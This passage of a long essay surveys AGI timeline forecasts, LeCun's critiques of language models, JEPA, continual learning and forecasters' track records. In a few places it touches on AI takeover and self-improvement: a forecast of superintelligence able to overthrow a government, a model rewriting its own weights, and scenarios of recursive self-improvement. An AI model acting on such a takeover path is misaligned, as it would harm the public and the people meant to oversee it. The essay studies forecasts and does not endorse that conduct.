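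Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and questions the assumptions, above all that a model never recovers from a mistake. Suppose a model that has gone wrong has a chance r, at each step, of noticing and getting back on course. The chance that it is on course after n steps is then

P = r/(e + r) + e/(e + r) × (1 − e − r)^n

With e still at 1%, this gives:

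| Chance of recovery per step | On course after 100 steps | On course after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0.004% |
| 1% | 57% | 50% |
| 10% | 91% | 91% |

If a model recovers from even some of its mistakes, the probability levels off instead of falling to zero. Miranda proposes fitting both formulas to real results but doesn't report any yet. Still, reasoning models do recover from mistakes, since RL has trained them to check their work.

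METR's time horizons limit how large e, LeCun's per-token error rate, can be even if models never recover from errors. Suppose a 16-hour task takes Claude Mythos Preview a million tokens. Since it succeeds about half the time, its chance of a fatal error can be at most about one in 1.4 million per token. If tokens grow in proportion to task length, each doubling of the horizon halves that limit. LeCun's formula could therefore be right about every model and still be of little use for predicting how long a task the next one can complete.

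### Proofs and new ideas

Mathematics is a hard test for this argument, since one wrong step can ruin a proof. In May 2026 LeCun said that AI tools were "still not very good at reasoning", according to Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026). In July Yuan Cao, who runs the start-up Unreasonable Labs, told the publication Transformer that a language model is like a net that always has holes, however densely it is woven. In Cao's view, a model can recombine what it has stored but can't produce truly new ideas without a symbolic system.

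Later results count against both claims. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results, which was more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a counterpart of the P ≠ NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, describes the two proofs, which both come with versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs.

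Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up only a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of people's results over the past decade. This suggests that AI did not simply try vast numbers of possible counterexamples. There is also no sign that OpenAI needed a replacement for language models. It published a next-token loss of 0.76 for a model it used on open problems, so that model still predicts text.

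LeCun can accept all this without giving up his main argument. He already expects language models to do well in fields as predictable as mathematics. Lean also gives a model instant, reliable feedback, which is rare in law or cooking.

The results are stronger evidence against an argument by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Patel called it "super implausible" that automated researchers without a child's basic learning abilities could work out how to learn as people do. The models of 2026 also lacked those abilities, yet they solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Finding a new learning algorithm takes experiments as well as reasoning, so models that succeed in mathematics may still fail to find one. But an inability to learn like a child clearly doesn't rule out original research.

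### Understanding the physical world

LeCun's case is stronger where there is no proof checker. In LeCun and Manyika, he argues that a system with a world model can plan its way through a situation it has never met, whereas developers must train a language model for every situation it may face. They can cover the common questions, but the rare ones are endless, and on those a system that seemed brilliant may fail at something basic.

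A model trained to predict the next token can learn a model of the world behind the text, but accurate predictions don't prove that it has learned a good one. Transformer's survey describes two experiments that show this. In 2022 researchers trained a small GPT on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules. Its internal activity still came to represent the board, and it used this representation to play. In a later study, transformers learned to predict driving directions in New York almost perfectly, but the map inside them contained nonsensical routes. Accurate predictions don't prove that a JEPA has learned a good world model either, as LeJEPA showed with the simulated arm and H-JEPA with the robot videos.

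The sceptics' predictions have held up best in household robotics. LeCun could still make his points about domestic robots and self-driving cars in October 2026, The Korea Times reported. Patel blames the learning algorithms, pointing out in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that a person can learn to operate a humanoid or a robot arm by remote control within hours, so the machines themselves are good enough for useful work. Yet millions of hours of demonstrations have not taught AI to do complex, open-ended tasks with them.

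This is good evidence that something is missing, but it doesn't show that the missing thing is JEPA. RoboJEPA was short of robot data too, and the π models beat it at pick-and-place tasks.

### Learning on the job

Patel's main complaint is that models don't learn from the work they do. In the December 2025 essay, a biologist has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel answers that work consists of hundreds of such tasks, which vary by lab and by day, and that nobody will set up a training run for each, whereas a person can learn them from a few corrections.

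Developers freeze a model's weights before release partly because training on new material tends to overwrite what the model has already learned, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. With their weights frozen, models keep notes between sessions instead. Patel (2026), in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, compares this to students who each try the saxophone once, fail, and leave written advice for the next, none of whom will play well on the first attempt however good the advice becomes.

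Optimists reply that a large enough context window would make this kind of learning unnecessary. Patel sets out their case in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. New employees often take six months to become worth their pay, so a lab could try to fit those six months into the window. The amount of text isn't a serious obstacle. Patel estimates that a person hears and reads 2,000 words an hour, so six months of full-time work comes to about two million words, and several models already accept one to two million tokens. Using all that text well is harder, because models get worse as the context grows. Amodei told Patel that one cause may be training on shorter contexts than users need.

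*When Memories Get Good* adds high-quality summaries and detailed documentation to the long context. That could be enough for office work where most of what a newcomer has to learn is already written down. It would help much less with learning a skill like playing the saxophone.

Other researchers let the weights change. Google's Titans design has a small memory module that updates when something surprising happens, while the main model stays fixed. Google's Nested Learning, from November 2025, combines layers that change quickly with layers that change slowly. HOPE, a model built this way, beat standard transformers on several benchmarks, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. But it had at most 1.3 billion parameters, and Google didn't test whether it could acquire new skills in real settings. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, said HOPE probably just forgets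 a little less.

In November 2026 Jiajun Fan and colleagues had a 27-billion-parameter model edit its own weights. The commentator Downes (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, thinks people may come to see their paper as a turning point. Faisal (2026) describes the main experiment in *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights*. The model examined its failures on mathematics problems and found an internal direction that separated the answers it finished from those that ran out of tokens. Weakening that direction made it 6.6 percentage points more accurate on 490 new problems. The result is impressive, but the model corrected an existing fault and had graded answers to work from, whereas a new employee has to learn unfamiliar facts and skills from a manager's passing remarks.

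Optimists' forecasts about continual learning haven't done well either. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026, but in August Patel still described it as not yet working. In December 2025 Patel had expected labs to release a first version within a year, and a human-level version to take another 5 to 10 years.

How much this matters depends on the threshold. A typical person can learn a new job over a few weeks and remember it, so the team in Legg's test would probably test an AI on that. Automated AI research depends on it less, because a lab can retrain its own models every few months on what they have done. JEPA offers no ready solution. LeCun and colleagues in New York have developed a world model that adapts while it plans, for instance when an object weighs less than expected (NYU Center for Data Science, *The CDS Monthly Research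 Feature*, 2026), but they had to add that ability.

### How much data people need

Patel estimates that a person has heard and read about 200 million words by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, roughly 100,000 to a million times as much.

LeCun makes nearly the opposite comparison. In July he argued that a young child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online (Dina 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). If rich visual data explains why children are so capable, training models on more video should help. Patel doubts that the data explains it, because people who are blind or deaf take in much less sensory data and have the same general intelligence. If Patel is right, the difference between children and chatbots lies in how people learn.

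Could a much bigger model close the gap? In Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, an infinitely large model has no loss from its size. Starting from the compute-optimal split, it could reach the same loss with its data divided by

(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

That is about 8.5 with their constants and 7 with Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected ones. Either is tiny beside a factor of 100,000.

Defenders of current methods object that comparing a model with a baby is unfair, because the model starts from random weights and the baby starts with an evolved brain. Patel replies that the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, far too little to store a trained network, though evolution may have found better learning rules. A fairer comparison would use a pretrained model, which can often use an unfamiliar notation after one example in its prompt but doesn't retain it after the session ends.

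Patel accepts the most practical reply, which is that a lab pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions, so it can afford to be extremely wasteful. That works wherever data is plentiful or a computer can generate and score practice tasks, but it works badly for household robots, and for jobs such as winning court cases, where each attempt takes months and nobody can rerun it a thousand times.

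### How soon could a new paradigm arrive?

AGI could still be near even if language models lack something essential, Scott Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a May 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten. If AGI needs an advance as big as the transformer, which is nine years old, Lindy's law gives a 25% chance of one within three years (3/(9 + 3)) and an 18% chance within two. For an advance as big as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25% in about five years.

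These are chances of an invention, though, and a forecast to 2028 needs a finished system. The transformer appeared in 2017 and ChatGPT in 2022. Counting from 5 December 2026, and from the transformer's publication in June 2017, the delay changes the result a great deal:

| Time from invention to full scale | Chance it is ready before 1 January 2028 | Chance it is ready by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
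| None | 10% | 18% |
| 6 months | 6% | 14% |
| 1 year | 1% | 10% |
| 2 years | 0 | 1% |
| 5 years | 0 | 0 |

Alexander expects a short delay, because most of those five years went into scaling up and the labs now have the chips. The spread of reasoning models supports this. Within a year of o1-preview, xAI was probably spending almost as much on RL as on pretraining. But reasoning models were still transformers, so labs could build on models and software they already had. With a new architecture, a lab would have to write efficient software, test the design at several sizes and then do a final training run of three or four months. If the design needed a new kind of data, such as recordings of robots, chips alone wouldn't be enough. So a year from invention to full scale seems quick but possible.

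AI's help with research could make up for this. If AI doubled the pace of discovery, the roughly 13 months left for the invention after a one-year delay would yield as much progress as 26 months without that help, and the chance by the end of 2028 would return to 18%. However, METR's doubling at Anthropic was in improving existing kinds of model, and at OpenAI the core ideas still come mostly from people. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* predicts that the first AI researchers will generalise less well than people and need more data, partly offsetting their speed and numbers. A commenter on Patel's December essay was more optimistic, suggesting that automation might compress the last 5 to 15 years of work on continual learning into one to three.

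Labs may also start looking for a new architecture too late. Alexander thinks they won't risk a new paradigm while scaling still works, and will try ideas they already have once it stops. In Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026), LeCun likewise describes the companies as stuck in a trench, afraid that leaving the dominant approach would put them behind. If language models didn't stall until early 2028, even a few months of searching would use up most of the time left. But OpenAI has already hired Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, to study new architectures, and the former DeepMind researcher David Silver has raised more than $1 billion for a company that wants AI to learn entirely from its own experience.

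Any missing idea may be much smaller than the transformer. Hassabis puts the chance that AGI still needs "one or two big ideas" at roughly 50%, according to the publication Transformer. If one idea is missing, and it is as big as the transformer and takes a year to scale, it has about a 10% chance of being ready by the end of 2028. The chance that no idea is missing by then is therefore 50% plus half of 10%, or 55%. If the idea is only as big as long reasoning (the last advance of that size came in 2024) and takes six months to scale, the chance rises to about 70%. Both figures are upper limits on the chance that AGI as Hassabis defines it arrives by then, because everything else would also have to go right, and two ideas would take longer than one.

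### What JEPA could contribute by 2028

JEPA dates from 2022, so using it doesn't require a new invention. It could replace language models, work beside them, or become part of how labs train them.

A new architecture is very unlikely to replace today's models by 2028, even on LeCun's timetable. He has said that world models might take about a decade to mature (Fortune, 2025). He told Manyika that AI needs "a few conceptual breakthroughs", and that an idea can take 5 to 30 years to go from publication to changing an industry. In September 2026 he said that superhuman intelligence would not appear within three years. He does expect the industry to recognise the shift to a new paradigm by early 2027, according to a podcast description reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, but recognition would come well before a finished system. OpenAI trained GPT-3 three years after the transformer was introduced,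 whereas JEPA is four years old and its training runs are still tiny compared with those of leading language models. No JEPA has come close to matching language models at reasoning and using tools, which a replacement would also have to do.

JEPA is much more likely to work beside a language model. The language model could supply the goal, such as putting the cups in the dishwasher, and a JEPA could work out how to move the robot's arm. An encoder like V-JEPA 2's might also prevent some of the visual mistakes that would make a system fail Legg's test. Using JEPA this way would improve the odds of meeting LeCun's test more than those of meeting any other threshold, but probably not by much before 2029, because so little robot data exists. World-model researchers also hope to build planners that can break an abstract goal, such as entering a new market, into steps. Such planners would matter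 for knowledge work, but JEPA's planning results so far come from robots and simulated environments.

JEPA would be easiest to adopt as an extra training objective, because a lab could keep its transformers and most of its software. Nobody has yet shown that LLM-JEPA's gains carry over to the pretraining of a leading model. If they did, and the extra objective doubled what a lab got from its pretraining compute, the improvement would equal about 13 months of ordinary progress at the 1.9-fold yearly gain from better data and design that Patel and Han measured. Some of that improvement would already be counted in the existing trends, which depend on labs finding improvements of this kind.

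## What forecasters expect, and how they have done

Hassabis thinks AGI is about as likely to need another big idea as not, yet he expects it within two to three years. Other forecasters give dates from 2027 to the next century. Some disagree with him about how fast AI will improve, while others disagree mainly about what would count as AGI.

Legg held the same forecast for almost 15 years. At the end of 2011, he gave AGI a 50% chance by 2028, according to IT之家's *谷歌 DeepMind 联合创始人*, a Chinese news report from 2023. That looked wildly optimistic when the prevailing view put AGI 50 to 100 years away, according to ITPro Today's *DeepMind Co-founder* (2024). He was still "comfortable" with 50% in September 2026, CNA reported. On 25 November he raised it to a provisional 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Hassabis has moved much further, with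 the middle of his range coming about four years closer in ten months. Tom's Guide gives his earlier estimates as five to ten years in December 2025 and around 2030 in May 2026.

Some of the earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI. On 10 November, its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave medians between May and November 2027 for a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a lab would rather rely on AI alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), puts the chance of reaching that point in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%. Paul Christiano, who pioneered the training of AI from human feedback and recently joined OpenAI's board, told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that there was a one-in-three chance of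 superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year.

In December 2025, Patel expected AGI in a decade or two, but by November 2026 he expected superintelligence by 2030 (*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, 2026). Marcus expects no AGI this decade (*Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, 2026). Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who debated Kokotajlo in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), is somewhere in between. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites an average of the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and a survey of AI researchers.

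Grouped by threshold, the forecasts are as follows. They date from 2026 unless the table gives another year.

| Threshold | Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal AGI | Legg | 65% before 2028 |
| Automated AI research | AI Futures Project | Medians from May to November 2027 |
| | Mowshowitz | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| | Clark | Over 60% by the end of 2028 |
| All white-collar work | AI Futures Project | 35–65% before 2028 |
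| More competent than any human expert | Kokotajlo | Over 50% before 2029 |
| | Erdil | About 20% before 2029 |
| Hassabis's full list of abilities | Hassabis | October 2028 to October 2029 |
| | Legg (2025) | Three to six years after minimal AGI |
| | Marcus | Not this decade |
| Superintelligence | Christiano | One in three by November 2027 |
| | Patel | By 2030 |
| | LeCun | Not before September 2029 |
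| AGI, as forecasting sites define it | Metaculus and Manifold (2025) | 50% by 2030 |
| Full automation | Erdil | Median 2040 |
| | AI researchers (2023 survey) | Median 2047 or 2116 |

Much of the spread in forecasts comes from differing definitions. Given Legg's estimate of the gap between minimal and full AGI, reported by The Decoder, someone could expect minimal AGI in 2027 and still agree with Marcus about this decade. The survey's two medians are 69 years apart, though they come from the same group of researchers. One is for when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the other is for when they would do the same for every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so the gap suggests that the respondents had no firm date in mind for either.

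Kokotajlo and Erdil are forecasting the same event, so their disagreement is about the future. Marcus and Hassabis also share a definition, and their dates could turn out to be only months apart, but Marcus thinks AI is not close.

No one in the table gives a probability that AI will pass LeCun's test. The closest forecast is Erdil's prediction that in 2027 AI will control robots well enough to do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Such robots would meet LeCun's demand for competence at one chore, but not his demand that a robot learn a new chore as quickly as a person.

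The AI Futures Project and Christiano both assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. A 20% chance of a slowdown long enough to matter would lower a 50% forecast to 40%.

### How the AI Futures Project's model works

The AI Futures Project's forecasts start from a computer model of AI progress. The model's main variable is effective compute, and its inputs include projections of a leading lab's computing power and human workforce. As effective compute grows in the model, AI takes over coding first, and then the choice of which experiments to run. Faster coding and better choices produce more algorithmic progress from the same chips, which raises effective compute again. The forecasters each choose their own ranges for the uncertain numbers, and the program runs many simulated futures with values drawn from those ranges.

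The first milestone is the Automated Coder. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines it as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. By August 2026 the forecasters were estimating its date mainly from "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up coding. In a simplified version of the model, the part of the uplift above 1 grows exponentially:

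months until the Automated Coder = d × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1))

Here u is today's uplift, U is the uplift at which the milestone arrives, and d is the number of months in which u − 1 doubles. Kokotajlo's median values were 2, 20 and 5, which give 21 months. Changing one value at a time, and counting from mid-August 2026, gives:

| Assumption | Months | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 | May 2028 |
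| Doubling every 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| An uplift of 32 needed | 25 | September 2028 |
| An uplift of 1.2 today | 33 | May 2029 |

The forecast date depends most on today's uplift from AI, which is hard to measure. Anthropic's staff reported a typical uplift of 4x in April, while METR's second trial with developers found at most 1.2x, though it probably underestimated the effect.

Earlier versions relied on METR's time horizon and were even more sensitive to one assumption, that each doubling would take less time than the last. Suppose the 80% horizon is 9 hours now, the next doubling takes 3.6 months, and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The horizon then becomes infinite after 36 months. The forecasters argued that the horizon must eventually become infinite if AI is ever to beat people at tasks of every length. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog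 objected that nobody does more than about ten years of software engineering in a career, so an 80% horizon of ten years would already be superhuman.

That objection means the horizon need not become infinite, but the acceleration still greatly affects the forecast date. If ten years of work is 20,000 hours, a horizon that keeps doubling every 3.6 months reaches that length in 40 months, in April 2030. With the 10% acceleration, it takes 25 months, which is right at the end of 2028. We can't yet tell from METR's data which of these two curves is right.

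### What METR's report did to the model

Using estimates from METR's assessment of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In their forecasts from less than three months earlier, a speed-up that large by November was very unlikely. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, gave it less than a 4% chance.

They responded by keeping the model and discarding every simulated future that didn't match. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher in the remaining futures was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the median date was later, because progress in the futures that met this requirement had accelerated less abruptly than in many of the others.

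Filtering is reasonable if the model's structure is right and only its parameters were off. But the model gave a 1.7-fold speed-up only a 4% chance, so the speed-up is also evidence against the model itself. Suppose there was beforehand a 10% chance that the structure was badly wrong, and a 30% chance of such a speed-up if it was. The speed-up then raises the chance that the structure is badly wrong to 0.03/(0.03 + 0.036), or about 45%. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error and could not reach a strong conclusion.

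They also used simpler methods. Extending the recent improvement in research taste, with no further speed-up from automation, gives July or September 2027. Extending staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. Extending Anthropic's figures for how much of its research is automated gives late 2027. The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of the methods depend on data from one company, and people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

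Much also depends on METR's estimate, and Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions. At the low end of METR's range, progress would be 1.3 times as fast as before. If AI caused 80% of that increase, AI alone would make progress about 1.24 times as fast, which is within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that Greenblatt had expected for the year, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

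Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. This is a better objection to superintelligence in 2027 than to a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, because extrapolating research taste doesn't require a self-sustaining loop. Naam wrote in September, before METR's report, and admitted that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI and that "I could well be next".

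### Forecasts that were too slow

Cotra has described her own errors more openly than most forecasters. Her 2020 Biological Anchors report used the human brain and other biological quantities to estimate how much computing power AGI would need, then estimated when developers would have that much. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits the report with anticipating the AI boom, but judges its main forecast, AGI around the 2050s, to be about 20 years too late. A forecast like this can be right about the process and still miss the date badly, because small differences in growth rates compound. If AGI needs a million times today's effective compute, it arrives in 20 years when effective compute doubles every year, and in 10 years when it quadruples.

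On 14 January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, and she gave a 60% chance to a range of about 15 to 40 hours. Five weeks later, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours. The model had succeeded at least once on 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours. In March, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that it was no longer very plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks by December, and she guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours.

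The correction may have been too large. Todd's estimate of 30 to 40 hours for the best available models is above Cotra's January median but within her range, and well below 100. Todd inferred this from benchmark scores, and unreleased models may do better. But if Todd is right, the January forecast was about half a doubling too low and the March forecast was at least one and a quarter doublings too high.

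Kokotajlo's forecasts have also swung back and forth:

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

The dates are for different milestones, and the Automated Coder should come before the superhuman AI researcher, so the change since January is larger than the difference between the dates. Lifland's median for the superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027 in a single update. Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of these changes but thinks people should have made them months earlier. Anthropic had already estimated its speed-up at 1.5 or more in a publication six weeks before METR's report.

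Many forecasters had postponed their dates just before progress sped up. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* (2026), a Romanian report based on an article in The Guardian, quotes the risk expert Malcolm Murray as saying that many people had pushed back their forecasts over the past year because AI's performance was so uneven. Twyman's *Daily AI Report from D.C* describes two other cases. The podcaster Rob Wiblin concluded that AI development was in a slump and later publicly admitted he was wrong. Karpathy said in October 2025 that AGI was another decade away, but by December he was writing that AI agents were dramatically changing programmers' work.

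Wiblin's claim of a slump was about the present, and it was wrong. So was the claim by Ge and colleagues that the time horizon had passed its inflection point in June 2025. Karpathy's ten-year forecast for AGI has nine years left to run, and excellent coding agents don't refute it. The plateau forecasts that can be checked by now have generally failed, while forecasts about AGI itself remain open.

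Greenblatt's sceptical forecast in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) has held up better. He thought AI was unlikely to reach 80% reliability on month-long tasks by the start of 2028. A working month is about 167 hours, a little over four doublings from today's 9 hours. At METR's fast rate, that would take 15 months, until March 2028. AI could still get there sooner, but his forecast is not obviously wrong, even after a year of faster progress than he expected.

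### Forecasts that were too fast

In Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues' *AI 2027* (2025), AI automates coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. The group considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median forecasts were later. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggested reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast one, though people often treat it as the group's central forecast.

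*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the AI 2027 scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised this estimate to about 75% in July. If the pace stays at 75%, the period from automated coding to superintelligence would run from about August 2027 to December 2028, instead of spanning 2027 as in the scenario.

The average also hides errors in both directions. The newsletter Second Thoughts notes that the 65% came mostly from figures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction. By the project's own estimate, AI's boost to research was 17% of what the scenario had predicted for that date. Leading labs' revenue was 80% of the prediction and later exceeded it. By November, Lifland and colleagues thought the boost to research was five months ahead of the scenario. But according to Naam, agents' 80% time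 horizon on real research tasks was less than a hundredth of what the scenario implied.

The scenario seems to have been roughly right about how much AI would help by late 2026, but much too optimistic about how long AI could work on its own. A superhuman AI researcher needs to be able to work on its own for long periods as well as be helpful.

Anthropic predicted that "powerful AI", which Amodei has described as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, would exist by early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but considers it unlikely to come true. The mathematical results of 2026 meet the description in one field. Meeting it across most fields would take extraordinary progress within a few months, since in October Claude was still mostly assisting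 Anthropic's own researchers.

Extending recent growth can also produce absurd results. Twyman cites Wiblin's calculation that if Anthropic's revenue had kept growing at its early-2026 pace, it would have equalled the world's output in early 2028.

In these cases, forecasters have more often predicted too late a date for what AI can do in well-specified software and mathematics tasks, and too early a date for AI working reliably without people. That record supports short timelines for automated AI research more than for the other thresholds, although AI research also involves choosing experiments, which is not a well-specified task.

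### Do incentives explain the dates?

AI companies benefit when investors and job applicants think AGI is close. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, and Mowshowitz notes in *AI #192* that what it tells investors differs from its other public statements. Hassabis acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AGI more seriously. But in January he had objected to turning AGI into "a marketing term", and at that time he expected AGI much later than other lab leaders did.

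LeCun has the opposite interest because his company, AMI Labs, is worth more if language models stall. Marcus would lose credibility if pure scaling led to AGI. Groups worried about AI safety attract more attention and support when danger seems near. Lifland and colleagues use their short timelines to argue for an industry-wide pause.

The forecasts mostly lean as you would expect from these interests, but people also choose their jobs based on their beliefs. Someone who expects AGI in 2027 is more likely to join a lab or a safety group, while those who think language models are a dead end are more likely to found a rival company. LeCun proposed JEPA three years before AMI Labs existed, and Legg published his forecast when AGI was a fringe subject.

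Changes of mind that go against someone's interest are better evidence. The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model put full coding automation three to five years later than its previous model had, which weakened the case for urgent action and drew headlines saying the end of the world had been postponed. Greenblatt rejected Anthropic's short timeline even though he works on AI safety. Patel shortened his forecast after arguing publicly for a year and a half that models' poor learning would hold them back. This suggests that these forecasters respond to evidence, though their current dates may still be wrong.

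Forecasters can also say in advance how new evidence would change their forecasts. METR (2025) tried this in a pilot study with eight AI forecasting experts and ten "superforecasters", people with exceptional records at predicting events. The participants estimated how likely AI progress was to become more than three times faster if AI matched top human researchers on various research tasks by 2027. If Lifland had said beforehand how far a doubling of Anthropic's pace would move his median, it would be easier to judge whether a three-year shift was too much.
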